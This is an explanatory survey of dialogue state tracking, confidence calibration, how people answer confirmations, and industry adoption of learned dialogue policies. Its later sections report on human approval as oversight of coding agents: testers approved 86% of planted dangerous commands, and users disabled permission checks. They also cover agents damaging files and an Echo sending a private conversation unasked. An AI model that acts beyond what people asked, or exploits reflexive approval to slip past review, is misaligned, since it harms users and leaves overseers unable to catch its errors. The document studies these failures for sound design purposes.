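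| | Changing goals | New subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 31 from 9 teams | 28 from 7 teams |
| Test calls with a changed goal | 44.5% | 16.5% |
| Highest score so far (baseline) | 61.9% | 55.5% |
| Best baseline | 71.9% | 57.5% |
| Best entry | 78.4% | 64.6% |
| Entries more accurate than the best baseline | 14 | 14 |

In the restaurant challenge, the best baseline used essentially the same rule as Žilka and colleagues. (The published formula seems to be missing a "1 −".) A tracker that simply keeps the highest-scoring value fails when people change their minds, because the new value has to outscore the old one. Switching to the rule gained ten points, and the best entry added another 6.5. In the third challenge, where fewer callers changed their goals, the same switch gained almost nothing.

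Teams in the restaurant challenge also reported results on practice calls, which overestimated their lead over the baseline in every case, sometimes by a lot. In the third challenge, some trackers did worse, relative to the baseline, on the slots they had trained on than on new ones. Henderson and colleagues suggest that these trackers were tuned too closely to the familiar slots and used more general models for the new ones. Strong and weak entries differed mainly in how often they left a slot empty when the caller had given a value. Wrong values were about equally common in all entries.

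Smith, in *Comparative Error Analysis of Dialog State Tracking*, found that different approaches to the restaurant task made different types of error and that none was best throughout. Despite these differences, combining the trackers by averaging the probabilities of all the entries lowered accuracy to 76.5%. Henderson and colleagues took this as a sign that the trackers shared many errors because they had learned from the same data. A model that learned how much weight to give each tracker reached 79.8%, but it trained on other calls from the test set, an advantage a working system wouldn't have.

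### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

A tracker is well calibrated if the values to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time, and the same holds for its other probabilities. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that were right. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighted by the size of the group:

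ECE = Σₖ (nₖ/N) · |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of predictions in group k and N is the total. Suppose four trackers make the same ten predictions, seven of them right, and differ only in their confidence.

| Tracker | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 for five (four right), 0.6 for five (three right) | 70% | 0 | 0.62 |
| B | 1.0 for all ten | 70% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
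| C | 0.7 for all ten | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.99 for the seven right, 0.95 for the three wrong | 70% | 0.29 | 1.00 |

The calibration error for B is the gap between 1.0 and 0.7. For D, it is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.29. The last column is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a correct prediction gets higher confidence than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Assigning confidence at random gives an AUC of 0.5.

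Suppose the system accepts any value scored above 0.75 and asks the user to confirm the rest. With tracker A, it accepts five values, one of them wrong, and confirms five. With B or D, it accepts all ten, including the three errors. With C, it confirms all ten, because C's scores are perfectly calibrated but don't distinguish the doubtful predictions from the others.

Tracker D is the easiest to repair. Its confidence scores are far too high, but they are lower when it is wrong than when it is right, so a threshold of 0.97 would catch every error. No threshold helps B or C, which need better evidence about individual turns.

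Ten predictions are far too few for a real test. A perfectly calibrated tracker that made five predictions at 0.8 would get exactly four right only 41% of the time. The calibration error is also an average over all turns, so it can hide errors among the few near-certain predictions on which a system would base an irreversible action.

In the restaurant challenge, the most accurate tracker gave poor probabilities. The challenge measured probability quality on a scale from 0, for full confidence in the right state, to 2, for full confidence in a wrong one. The most accurate tracker was right 78.4% of the time and scored 0.735. If it had given the same answers with full confidence, it would have scored 2 × 0.216 = 0.43, so it must have given far too little probability to states that were right. Another tracker, with 76.8% accuracy, scored 0.346. The first tracker is the better choice for a system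 that uses only the top answer, but a system that has to decide when to confirm would probably do better with the second.

### Certain and wrong

By 2020, the usual test was MultiWOZ, a collection of written conversations between people about topics such as hotels, trains and restaurants. The most accurate trackers, all neural networks, got the whole dialogue state right on just over 55% of turns. Van Niekerk, Heck and colleagues (2020) write in *Knowing What You Know* that on almost every second turn these trackers "place full confidence in an incorrect dialogue state".

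One wrong slot makes the whole state wrong, so this figure understates how often individual slots are right. A tracker that gets each of ten slots right 94% of the time, independently, will have all ten right on only 54% of turns. But one wrong slot can still put a hotel booking on the wrong night, and a tracker that outputs a single state doesn't show the policy which slot to check.

Ordinary training causes some of this overconfidence, because it rewards a network for pushing the probability of the labelled value towards 1. Van Niekerk and colleagues used a target that leaves a little probability for the other values. They also trained ten copies of a tracker on different random samples of the conversations and averaged their probabilities, which lowers confidence when the copies disagree.

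The ensemble cut the calibration error by more than half compared with a single tracker trained in the ordinary way, and raised accuracy from 46.8% to 48.4%. The true value of every slot was among its top three candidates on 84% of turns, up from 70%. The ensemble was still less accurate than the best trackers that output a single state, so a designer who wanted a better estimate of when the tracker was wrong had to accept a less accurate first guess.

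### Did better probabilities help the policy?

In *Uncertainty Measures in Neural Belief Tracking and the Effects on Dialogue Policy*, Van Niekerk, Malinin and colleagues (2021) tested whether a system could use this information. Ten copies took 768 milliseconds per turn, so the researchers trained a single network that imitates them in about a tenth of the time. Another version also learned to reproduce how much the copies disagreed. Disagreement suggests that the input is unlike the training data, whereas if the copies are all equally unsure, that suggests the input itself is unclear.

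For each tracker, the researchers trained policies that received only the top values, treated as certain, and policies that also received measures of uncertainty. All the policies practised on a simulated user. Then 380 people recruited online held about 3,300 conversations with six of the systems, doing each task once with uncertainty and once without. These are the success rates, first without the uncertainty measures and then with them:

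| Tracker | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 78.7% → 83.3% | 49.0% → 67.1% |
| Imitation of the ensemble | 82.3% → 86.8% | 64.1% → 68.3% |
| Imitation that includes disagreement | 83.8% → 85.2% | 66.3% → 71.6% |

Within each row, the two systems have the same tracking accuracy, so accuracy can't explain the difference in success. Success rates were much lower with people than in simulation, but the gains from using uncertainty mostly persisted or grew, which is unusual in this field.

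The 18-point gain is probably too large to rely on. Without uncertainty, the single network did about 15 points worse with people than the other two trackers, although it tracked about as accurately. Each system in the trial used only one trained policy, and this network's policy may have coped unusually badly with people. The other gains, of four and five points, are more believable as general estimates. They are between one and a half and two standard errors if every conversation is treated as independent, though the researchers report all three gains as significant. People also judged success themselves, and earlier trials had found such judgements generous.

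A policy trained on recorded conversations can do worse if it learns from the true states instead of the tracker's imperfect output. In the study, a policy that first learned from the true states succeeded in 36.5% of simulated dialogues, compared with 46.1% for one that learned from the tracker's output. This is presumably because a policy that has only seen correct states doesn't learn to check them.

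### Language models as trackers

A language model can do the same job without special training. In *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking*, Sun, Dey and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the MultiWOZ conversations and asked it to fill in the slots and state its confidence in each answer. With a few examples in the prompt, it got the whole state right on 40.8% of turns.

GPT-4's stated confidence was almost useless for judging whether its answers were right. Its AUC was at most 0.54, where 0.5 is chance, and its calibration error was between 0.30 and 0.36. Asking the model for its confidence in a separate step made little difference.

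Sun and colleagues also trained Llama3-8B, a much smaller open model, on the task. Without examples in the prompt, it got 44.6% of turns right. The probabilities it gave its own output had an AUC of 0.72 and a calibration error of 0.16. They then fitted a simple formula that combined these probabilities with two other scores. The calibration error fell to 0.018, but the AUC rose only to 0.725, which means that when a right value is compared with a wrong one, the wrong one would still get higher confidence more than a quarter of the time. The model's confidence scores were as easy to calibrate as tracker D's, but much worse at ranking right values above wrong ones.

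The correction also came from conversations in the same collection. The challenges suggest it would be less accurate for a different service, and an assistant that takes any request is constantly asked about new subjects.

Training didn't improve the confidence that Llama3 stated in words, which had an AUC of 0.51. The training targets were based on a model's rating of how hard each turn was, not on whether the answer was right. Easy turns got 0.9 or more, and hard turns got 0.7 to 0.8.

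GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may be better at this. But Matsnev's 2026 experiments showed a similar weakness when agents built on newer models, such as GPT-5.1, stated their uncertainty about a request.

Calibration can also change during a conversation. *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (2026) measures calibration error at each turn and finds that user feedback, such as an attempt at persuasion, can increase it. The work is mainly about whether a model's answers are true, not whether it interprets the request correctly. Still, a developer who checks an assistant's confidence only on opening requests could miss a problem that appears once the user pushes back.

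### What a recording can't show

In one call from the bus challenge, a passenger says they are leaving from Forbes Avenue and Murray Avenue. The system replies that it doesn't know any stops in the "moon neighborhood" and lists the routes it covers. The passenger then asks about the 61D.

If a better tracker had understood the two streets, the system would have asked for the destination next, and the passenger might never have mentioned the 61D at that point. But the recording stays the same, so the test scores the new tracker on turns that would not have happened if the system had been using it. The test also can't credit a tracker for letting the system ask a better question, because nobody recorded the answer. The organisers took test calls from different systems to imitate some of this mismatch.

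*Extrinsic Evaluation of Dialog State Tracking and Predictive Metrics for Dialog Policy Optimization* (Lee, 2014) found that better tracking leads to a better policy. Lee took the output of each challenge entry and used a method that learns a policy from conversations held by another system. The result is evidence that the tracking scores measure something relevant, but no caller spoke to the resulting policies. In the 2021 trial with people, pairs of systems with identical tracking accuracy had clearly different success rates, which shows that the relationship is loose.

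### When the labels are wrong

The scores also depend on how accurate the labels are. A known labelling error in the third challenge affected only 14 of more than 17,000 turns, but Henderson and colleagues thought it might have influenced the results for one slot. MultiWOZ has gone through several rounds of corrections. Van Niekerk and colleagues used version 2.1 and Sun and colleagues used 2.2, so their accuracy figures aren't directly comparable.

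Small rates of labeling error add up when every slot has to match. If each of five slots is independently mislabeled on 2% of turns, about 10% of turns have at least one wrong label, and even a perfect tracker would score only about 90%.

Wrong labels also distort measurements of calibration. Suppose a tracker gives its answers a probability of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time. If a random 10% of the labels are wrong, it will seem to be right about 86% of the time. A developer who corrects this apparent overconfidence will end up with a system that asks too many questions. A tracker that has learned to copy the annotators' mistakes will score higher than its true accuracy.

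Even a correct label records what a person said, which isn't always what they wanted. The standard labels in the Cambridge challenges give each slot the value the caller stated most recently. Under that rule, the correct departure point for the caller who gave up on Hamilton and said "Toronto" would be Toronto, and a tracker that still rated Hamilton most likely would score lower.

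## How people answer confirmations and correct errors

The caller who settled for Toronto had already repeated "Hamilton" to a system that kept recognizing it as "Hilton". A belief tracker can learn from such a reaction only if its user model predicts how people respond when a system asks for confirmation or misunderstands them. A wrong guess about those responses can cause errors, as when a caller to AT&T's bus system rejected "Friday" and asked for "today", and a hand-written assumption about the word "no" made the system rate the right day as unlikely. Several research groups have measured how people actually respond.

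### Telling a system that it is wrong

In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction*, Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues (2001) had 20 people plan train journeys by phone with two Dutch timetable systems. One system mostly used implicit confirmations and the other used only explicit ones. The researchers analysed 443 confirmations and the users' replies. A confirmation could be wrong because of a recognition error or a default assumption, such as that everyone wants to travel today.

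| | Explicit, right | Explicit, wrong | Implicit, right | Implicit, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of confirmations | 211 | 116 | 87 | 29 |
| Reply contains "yes" or similar | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reply contains "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Reply corrects a detail | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Average length in words | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

A system that waits for a "no" will miss over 40% of its errors after an explicit confirmation and about 85% after an implicit one. People usually just give the right value instead. After an explicit confirmation, a missing "yes" was the best single sign of an error. It caught 94% of the errors and was a false alarm 12% of the time. The few people who said "yes" to a wrong confirmation were probably agreeing with the part that was right, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel".

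In 211 cases, no user said "no" to a correct explicit confirmation, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of about 1%. A designer who sets this rate to zero in the user model on this evidence would repeat AT&T's mistake.

Errors that people let pass are harder to count. Krahmer and colleagues set aside 44 further replies in which the person accepted a wrong value, couldn't finish speaking or changed the subject. People therefore let through at most 44 of 189 errors, or 23%. That figure covers both explicit and implicit confirmations, so the rate for implicit ones alone could be much higher. Nuance's design guide *Requesting confirmation* warns that callers may not notice an error in an implicit confirmation, or may be reluctant to correct it, but gives no figures.

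Users who notice an error in an implicit confirmation can still struggle to correct it. One caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver at eight that evening, and the system asked which station they wanted to leave from on Saturday at eight in the morning to reach Utrecht. The caller had to answer the question and reject the day, time and destination in it. According to *Analysis of user behavior under error conditions in spoken dialogs*, people who discovered an error through an implicit confirmation were less likely to recover than people whose speech the system had rejected, and they took longer to do so.

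### Why the system often mishears the correction

Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts, in *Characterizing and Predicting Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, studied 152 calls that 39 students made to TOOT, an experimental train information line. Of the 2,328 things the students said, 672 were attempts to correct the system, and the system got something wrong in about 61% of those attempts.

People who think a listener has misheard them tend to hyperarticulate, which means speaking more slowly and loudly and exaggerating their pitch. This helps human listeners but not a recogniser trained on ordinary speech. Litman and colleagues found hyperarticulation in 52% of corrections and 12% of other turns. The TOOT system misrecognised 70% of hyperarticulated corrections and 52% of other corrections.

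About four in ten of the misrecognised corrections sounded normal, so unusual speech can't be the whole explanation. Recognisers also tend to repeat a mistake with the same caller, as the bus logs showed. Krahmer and colleagues cite Gina-Anne Levow's finding that the chance of a recognition error was 16% after a correct recognition and 44% after an error. Some of that gap will come from callers whom the recogniser handled badly throughout.

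TOOT got 43% of the information wrong in first corrections, 57% in second corrections and 63% in third. But only the hard cases reach a third attempt, so the rise doesn't prove that people were making things worse.

Recognition also depended on the form of the correction. TOOT misrecognized 45% of exact repetitions, 52% of corrections that left something out, 72% of paraphrases and 90% of corrections that added information. Its prompts influenced which form people chose. When it rejected an utterance and asked the student to repeat it, 59% of the corrections were repetitions, compared with about a third after a misunderstanding.

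The students made 1.3 corrections per task with a version of TOOT that confirmed explicitly, 4.6 with one that confirmed implicitly and 7.1 with one that didn't confirm. The implicit version needed fewer turns than the explicit one (11.7 against 13.4), yet students rated it much lower (24 out of 40 against 31). Saving turns evidently didn't make up for the extra corrections. But the explicit version also asked narrower questions, so its better results can't be attributed to confirmation alone.

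Systems can learn to spot corrections. A program using only information from the recogniser misclassified 16.4% of turns, compared with 29% for always guessing "not a correction". In *Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems*, Bohus and Rudnicky (2005) used people's replies to confirmations to train a model that revises the system's belief. The model clearly beat the usual hand-written rules. In a later trial, which Bohus describes in *Belief Updating in Spoken Language Interfaces*, this approach made real conversations more successful and efficient across a wide range of error rates.

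Hyperarticulation has no obvious counterpart in typing, but people probably also correct errors without saying "no" when they type. So an assistant should treat "the ones from 2024" as a possible correction even if it looks like a new request.

### Recovering from a non-understanding

When a dialogue system detects that it has understood nothing the user said, called a non-understanding, it has to choose what to say next. The study in which 46 people booked conference rooms with RoomLine also compared ten strategies for responding (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005, *Sorry, I Didn't Catch That!*). For one group of participants, RoomLine picked a strategy at random after each non-understanding. The strategy succeeded if RoomLine correctly understood the person's next turn.

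| What the system did | Next turn understood |
|---|---|
| Moved on to a different question | 64% |
| Gave full help, with progress so far and sample answers | 58% |
| Gave sample answers only | 57% |
| Repeated the question | 49% |
| Explained the question and gave sample answers | 49% |
| Asked the person to rephrase | 48% |
| Repeated the question in more detail | 38% |
| Said only that it might not have understood | 36% |
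| Asked the person to repeat | 34% |
| Stayed silent | 31% |

RoomLine used each strategy between 46 and 90 times, so the margins of error are around 12 percentage points. Chance could easily explain the order of the top three, but it doesn't readily explain how much worse the bottom four did than the others.

Moving on probably works because it gets the person to say something else. If RoomLine couldn't understand whether someone wanted a small or a large room, it stopped asking and offered a particular room. About half of the replies after moving on had new content, and RoomLine understood 63% of those. Sample answers help by giving people words that the recogniser can handle. People had heard at the start that they could get this help at any time by saying "help", but they did so in only 7 of 226 sessions.

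RoomLine could use the winning strategy of moving on only at points where another route to a booking existed, and those may have been easier. The score also doesn't account for the information that RoomLine gave up on. Not knowing what size of room a person wants does little harm if they can turn down the one offered, but an assistant that moves on without learning which drafts are "old" has to guess which ones the person means.

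For the remaining participants, Bohus listened in and chose the strategy himself, with a second or two to decide. Asking people to repeat themselves then worked 53% of the time, compared with 34% when the strategy was chosen at random. Someone who can hear the call knows whether a door slammed or the caller used a phrase that the system doesn't cover. Repetition should help in the first case but not in the second. Native speakers completed 85% of their tasks in both groups. Non-native speakers completed 57% with Bohus choosing and 32% with random choices, but the whole study included only 12 of them.

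Bohus and Rudnicky also estimated that misunderstandings hurt the odds of completing a task about 2.2 times as much as equally frequent non-understandings. That is close to the two-to-one ratio some designers had assumed.

### Operators who could only read the errors

People with no training in dialogue design also tend to move on, as Skantze found in *Exploring Human Error Handling Strategies*. In 40 Swedish conversations, eight operators guided eight users around a simulated campus. The operators could speak to the users but couldn't hear them. Instead, they read the output of a speech recogniser with a word error rate of about 42%, which showed less certain words in paler grey. The users knew they were talking to a person through a recogniser.

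When operators couldn't understand an utterance, they continued with the directions, said they hadn't understood, or asked about the user's surroundings, each about equally often. In one case, the user said "I pass the wooden house now", the screen showed "yes crossing address now", and the operator asked whether the user could see a restaurant sign.

Only this last kind of response led to better understanding of the user's next turn. The operator had a map and a guess about where the user was, and could test that guess directly with a question, without needing to know what the lost words had been.

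Users said afterwards that the operators had almost always understood them, which was far from true. Users' ratings of how well they themselves had done, on a scale from 0 to 6, fell by about half a point for each time an operator admitted to not understanding. Failures to understand that the operator didn't mention had no measurable effect. This result is tentative because it comes from only eight pairs of people.

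An assistant should ask questions about the task, as Skantze's operators did, but it should not hide its doubts, because a user who feels understood has no reason to correct anything. The operators could safely hide their doubts because a wrong guess would come to light at the next landmark, whereas a wrongly deleted draft may go unnoticed for months.

### Approving an agent's actions

An agent that writes code or manages files often asks permission for actions such as running a command. The prompt is partly a security check, but it is also an explicit confirmation, and may be the person's last chance to notice that the agent has misread the request.

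*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, a programming agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful user would approve just as many if 97% of the commands were fine.

In a controlled test, Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, one confirmation prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when this prompt came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts.

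The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may check more carefully when their own files are at risk. The decline over a session may also be partly a selection effect, since the people who click fastest see the most prompts. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, if people reviewed prompts reliably, only a very large bias could have produced a figure as low as 13.6%.

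By Anthropic's count, 62% of users have at some point avoided prompts by turning off permission checks or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this behaviour to "approval fatigue", in which people who approve many prompts stop paying close attention.

The prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that script to run. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often prompts work.

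The Dutch train callers were far more alert, perhaps because more than a third of the explicit confirmations they heard were wrong.

### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure it has read a request correctly, so the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of its reading, and it asks the user to confirm it. A "yes" multiplies those odds by the chance of a "yes" when the reading is right, divided by the chance of a "yes" when it is wrong.

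| Who is answering | "Yes" if right | "Yes" if wrong | Belief after "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone like the train callers | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0.993 |
| Someone like the coding testers | 97% | 86.4% | 0.910 |
| The same, after 50 prompts | 97% | 95% | 0.902 |
| Someone who approves everything | 100% | 100% | 0.900 |

A "yes" from the train callers multiplies the odds by 15, while a "yes" from the testers multiplies them by 1.12 and so hardly changes the belief. If the assistant misreads 100 out of 1,000 requests, users who answer as the testers did would stop about 14 of the misreadings and let 86 through.

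These rows are only illustrations. The 97% comes from Claude Code's real users and the 86.4% from the testers, and people may be better at spotting a misreading of their own request than a dangerous command. The first row overstates how well callers catch errors, because it leaves out the errors they accepted. If ten of the replies that Krahmer and colleagues set aside were a "yes" to a wrong explicit confirmation, the belief would be 0.984.

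An assistant that uses the wrong row can act on too little evidence. Suppose it needs a belief of 0.99 before it deletes something, and it assumes its user is as alert as a train caller. It will go ahead after one "yes", with an estimated error rate of about 1 in 140. If the user is like the testers, the actual rate will be 1 in 11. Adding "Are you sure?" won't help much, since the second click comes from the same habit as the first.

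A "no" from the same user is still useful. With the testers' figures, it lowers the belief from 0.90 to 0.67, which is a good reason to stop and ask what the person meant.

### Prompts that could catch a misreading

A confirmation prompt should state what will happen. A person who reads "Permanently delete 214 drafts, including three shared ones?" can see what they might object to, but they may not see it if the prompt shows only a command. The file-damage reports support this, as do the interviews and survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted and whether they could undo it. Neither the reports nor the paper measures how many more errors people would catch with such prompts.

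Using the person's own terms should also help, because they can compare the prompt with what they had in mind. But repeating the request doesn't help the assistant choose between different readings of it. If the assistant asks "Delete the old drafts?", someone who means drafts over a month old and someone who means drafts over a year old will both say yes. Asking "Delete the drafts you haven't opened since November?" can distinguish between them. This follows from the belief update, however attentive people are, although an inattentive person will approve either version.

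The best evidence for asking early comes from Anthropic alone. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes before the work, when changes take little effort, but it also describes the whole task and appears less often, so timing may not be the main reason. Some users will also have rejected plans that reflected their intent perfectly because they wanted a better plan.

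When two readings are plausible, the system can offer a choice such as "Older than a month, or older than a year?", which nobody can answer with a reflexive "yes". The telephone studies give some indirect support for asking this way, since callers readily supplied the right value when the system had it wrong. A hurried user could still pick the first option every time.

Whatever the wording, people will read prompts more carefully if there are fewer of them. Nuance advises designers to reserve explicit confirmation for when confidence is low, the system can't undo the action, or business rules require it, as with payments. An automatic check can do much of the routine screening for dangerous commands, and does it far better than people do, according to Anthropic's figures. But the check can't determine from a command whether the person who said "old" meant a month or a year.

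## Assistants in everyday use

In 2010, after about a decade of research on statistical dialogue management, companies that ran telephone systems still wrote most of their dialogue flows by hand. Their reasons had more to do with how companies sell and maintain these systems than with how well the research worked.

### Why companies kept the flow chart

A client who pays for a telephone system signs off a specification before anyone builds it. Pieraccini and Huerta (2008), in *Where Do We Go from Here?*, describe this document as a graph of all the dialogue states, with tables that give the exact wording of each prompt and the kinds of answer the system will accept. Under a rule they call "VUI-completeness" (VUI stands for voice user interface), the designers must specify what the system will do in every situation that might arise. A call may end only when the caller completes the task as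 specified or the system uses a fallback, such as a transfer to a human operator.

A learned policy doesn't fit this arrangement well because nobody has written down what it will do in each situation, such as when it assigns Boston a probability of 0.62 and the caller coughs.

Learned policies were also hard to maintain. Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, imagines a client who tries the system and is puzzled by one thing it does several turns into a call. In a hand-written flow, the developer finds the relevant condition and changes it. With a learned policy, the developer may have to adjust the rewards, states or transition probabilities and then retrain the policy, and any of these changes can affect what the system does elsewhere. Adding a state variable after launch also means relearning the whole policy.

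Paek, who worked at Microsoft, thought most developers would struggle to choose rewards, which researchers almost always set by intuition. Developers might do better to write rules they understood. In speech recognition, they already preferred hand-written grammars to statistical language models because they could predict exactly what a change to a grammar would do.

Paek also doubted some of the evidence. Researchers commonly tested a policy on the same simulated user that had trained it, which Paek called "essentially cheating". They also compared learned policies with hand-written rules that nobody had tuned to earn the same reward. A fair comparison with a confidence threshold, for example, would use the threshold that earns the most reward. Paek answered "Probably not" to the question of whether the method was ready for practical use, but also called it the best hope of automating dialogue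 management.

Companies did use statistical methods where the results would fit a specification. Pieraccini and Huerta give the example of a computer help desk. Most callers don't know whether their problem counts as hardware, software or networking, so a menu of those options doesn't help them. The system instead asks an open question, and a statistical classifier assigns the answer to one of a fixed set of categories. Because the categories are fixed, the flow chart can still cover every outcome.

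### Two attempts to use the method

Bui, van Schooten and Hofs, in *Practical dialogue manager development using POMDPs*, tried POMDPs on three applications at the University of Twente and had to simplify all of them drastically. A telephone question-answering system had thousands of possible key phrases, but the model could handle only one slot with up to ten values. A system for guiding rescuers out of a tunnel became unworkable above 30 values. A virtual guide to a music centre could cover only three or eight places, and visitors could no longer ask follow-up questions.

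Small changes in the rewards had large effects. The question-answering system tried to confirm a question before the caller had said anything, until the researchers added a tiny reward for asking an open question first. For the guide, they tried two programs for computing a policy. At a 60% error rate, one produced a policy that could get stuck in an endless conversation, and the other produced one that did worse than the hand-written rules.

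At an error rate of 20%, the learned policies usually did better. With eight places, the guide's policy earned an average reward of 5.08, compared with 4.04 for the hand-written rules. But the simulated visitors came from the POMDP's own model, so Paek's objection applies here too.

The most useful result may have been an idea for the hand-written systems. Some of the learned policies confirmed the same thing several times in a row, which the designers hadn't thought of doing. When Bui and colleagues copied this into their own rules, the rules improved significantly. (A real recogniser that repeats its errors would reduce the benefit.)

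Orange, the French telephone company, put a more limited kind of learning into commercial use on its 1013+ line, which helped people whose landlines had failed. The line took millions of calls a year and booked about 8,000 engineer appointments a week. Putois, Laroche and Bretier (2010) explain in *Enhanced Monitoring Tools and Online Dialogue Optimisation* that developers still drew the whole flow chart, but could include several alternatives at certain points. For example, the system might offer the caller an appointment or ask when would suit them, and it might call itself "I" or "we". A learning program chose between the alternatives on live calls, and the developers' design tool showed how each one was doing.

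This approach avoided two of the problems Paek had described. Developers had written every possible reply and could remove any of them. The reward was also easier to define than in most systems, because the task was complete when the caller explicitly accepted a specific appointment. The system didn't need to ask callers whether they were satisfied.

However, the program learned only which of the developers' alternatives worked best. Developers still had to design the flow, which was much of the work researchers had hoped to automate.

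### The researchers' reply

Lemon and Pietquin (2007), in *Machine Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, listed lower development and deployment costs for industry among the attractions of machine learning. They acknowledged that few dialogue systems had yet used POMDPs, because the calculations were demanding.

Three years later, Williams argued that researchers had overcome the problem of scale, and that a learned policy could now cover far more situations than a designer could keep in mind. Raising the share of calls handled without an operator by even a few percent would also be worth real money. Designers could still enforce business rules by writing limits on the policy's choices, as in AT&T's voice dialer.

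Putois and colleagues called this combination a great step towards industry but still found it unsuitable. Building and tuning the POMDP took skills that ordinary developers didn't have. Developers could restrict the policy's actions, but they couldn't see why it had picked one permitted action over another.

Williams partly agreed, conceding that nobody knew how best to set the rewards and that practitioners tried different values until the policy looked reasonable. Commercial developers also lacked suitable tools. Even so, Williams thought industry would probably adopt the method soon.

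That prediction seems to have been too optimistic. Orange's *From research to industry*, an undated article that mentions Siri, Cortana and the Echo, says adoption was still limited and describes the 1013 line as a very rare commercial success. Developers cared more about robust, readable and maintainable code than about performance. They still favoured simple systems even though learning had been shown to halve the number of failed dialogues.

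In *Automating spoken dialogue management design using machine learning*, Paek and Pieraccini explain what researchers needed to know about commercial work to influence it. According to Vaht's seminar slides on the paper, the compromise is to let developers control the overall flow while automating smaller decisions, such as how to confirm something or which prompt to use.

Industry's choice is therefore weak evidence about whether belief tracking infers users' intent more accurately, since a company could reject a more accurate system that it couldn't explain to a client. It is better evidence that companies don't adopt a method for its accuracy alone. Language-model assistants can't meet the old standard of VUI-completeness either, but companies have deployed them anyway, presumably because they can do things that flow charts can't. Their developers still face Paek's problem of fixing one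 bad action without changing others.

### Learning from people who try again

Voice assistants such as Alexa had so many users that they could learn from what people did after a failure. Someone who asks for a song and gets the wrong one will often stop it and ask again in different words. If the second request works, it shows what the person probably meant by the first. When many people make the same correction, the assistant can treat the first wording as if it were the second.

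Developers can use users' corrections as evidence about intent without asking users anything or paying people to label recordings. These corrections also help with repeated errors, which mislead a belief tracker. If a recogniser always mishears a certain title, the error will appear in thousands of conversations, followed by the same correction.

A single rephrasing is ambiguous, though. The caller who gave up on Hamilton and asked for Toronto also succeeded on a later attempt, and a program that learned from that call would learn to interpret "Hamilton" as Toronto. Pooling many users' requests reduces the effect of such accidents but creates another problem. If 70% of the people who use a phrase mean one song and 30% mean another, always choosing the first song will improve the average result but make the assistant consistently wrong for the minority.

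The method also depends on people noticing the error, as they will with a wrong song but may not with a message sent to the wrong person.

### The Echo that sent a conversation

In 2018, an Amazon Echo, a speaker that runs Alexa, recorded a family's private conversation at home in Portland, Oregon, and sent it to one of their contacts, though nobody had asked it to.

Amazon explained that the Echo had activated because something in the conversation sounded like "Alexa". It interpreted the talk that followed as a request to send a message. It asked aloud who the message was for, and interpreted more of the background talk as a name from the contact list. It then asked whether that name was right, and interpreted the conversation as "right".

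As precautions, the Echo asked for missing information and requested explicit confirmation before doing something it couldn't undo. But every answer came through the same microphone from people who were talking to each other, so the background talk that had caused errors in the earlier steps also answered the confirmation meant to catch them.

A hypothetical example shows how much correlation between errors matters. Suppose each of the four steps goes wrong once in 1,000 opportunities. If the errors were independent, all four would happen together once in a trillion. Now suppose that false awakenings usually happen near a lively conversation, where each of the three later steps goes wrong one time in 20. The chance of all four errors is then 1/1,000 × 1/8,000, or one in eight million. Amazon called the sequence unlikely, and for any one household it was, but a company with millions of speakers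 in use should expect an event with those odds to happen.

Sending the message would have been reasonable if someone had really given the Echo a request, a name and a "yes". The error was in the Echo's belief that someone had. The belief update needed to give enough weight to the possibility that nobody was talking to the device, which would have made the "yes" nearly worthless as evidence. A simpler remedy would have been to require a tap on a phone before sending a recording, which background talk could not have triggered.

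The incident shows that a spoken confirmation can fail completely even when no one makes a careless choice, though a single case can't show how often such errors happen.

### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Figures on everyday use are a better guide to frequency. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions from late 2025 to early 2026 with Claude Code, the programming agent whose permission prompts users nearly always approve. To protect users' privacy, a language model read and classified the sessions, so the researchers couldn't check the conversations by hand.

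Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more on complex tasks, but the increase was smaller. Overall, the agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

These were the most common reasons for each, from separate samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
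|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
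| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

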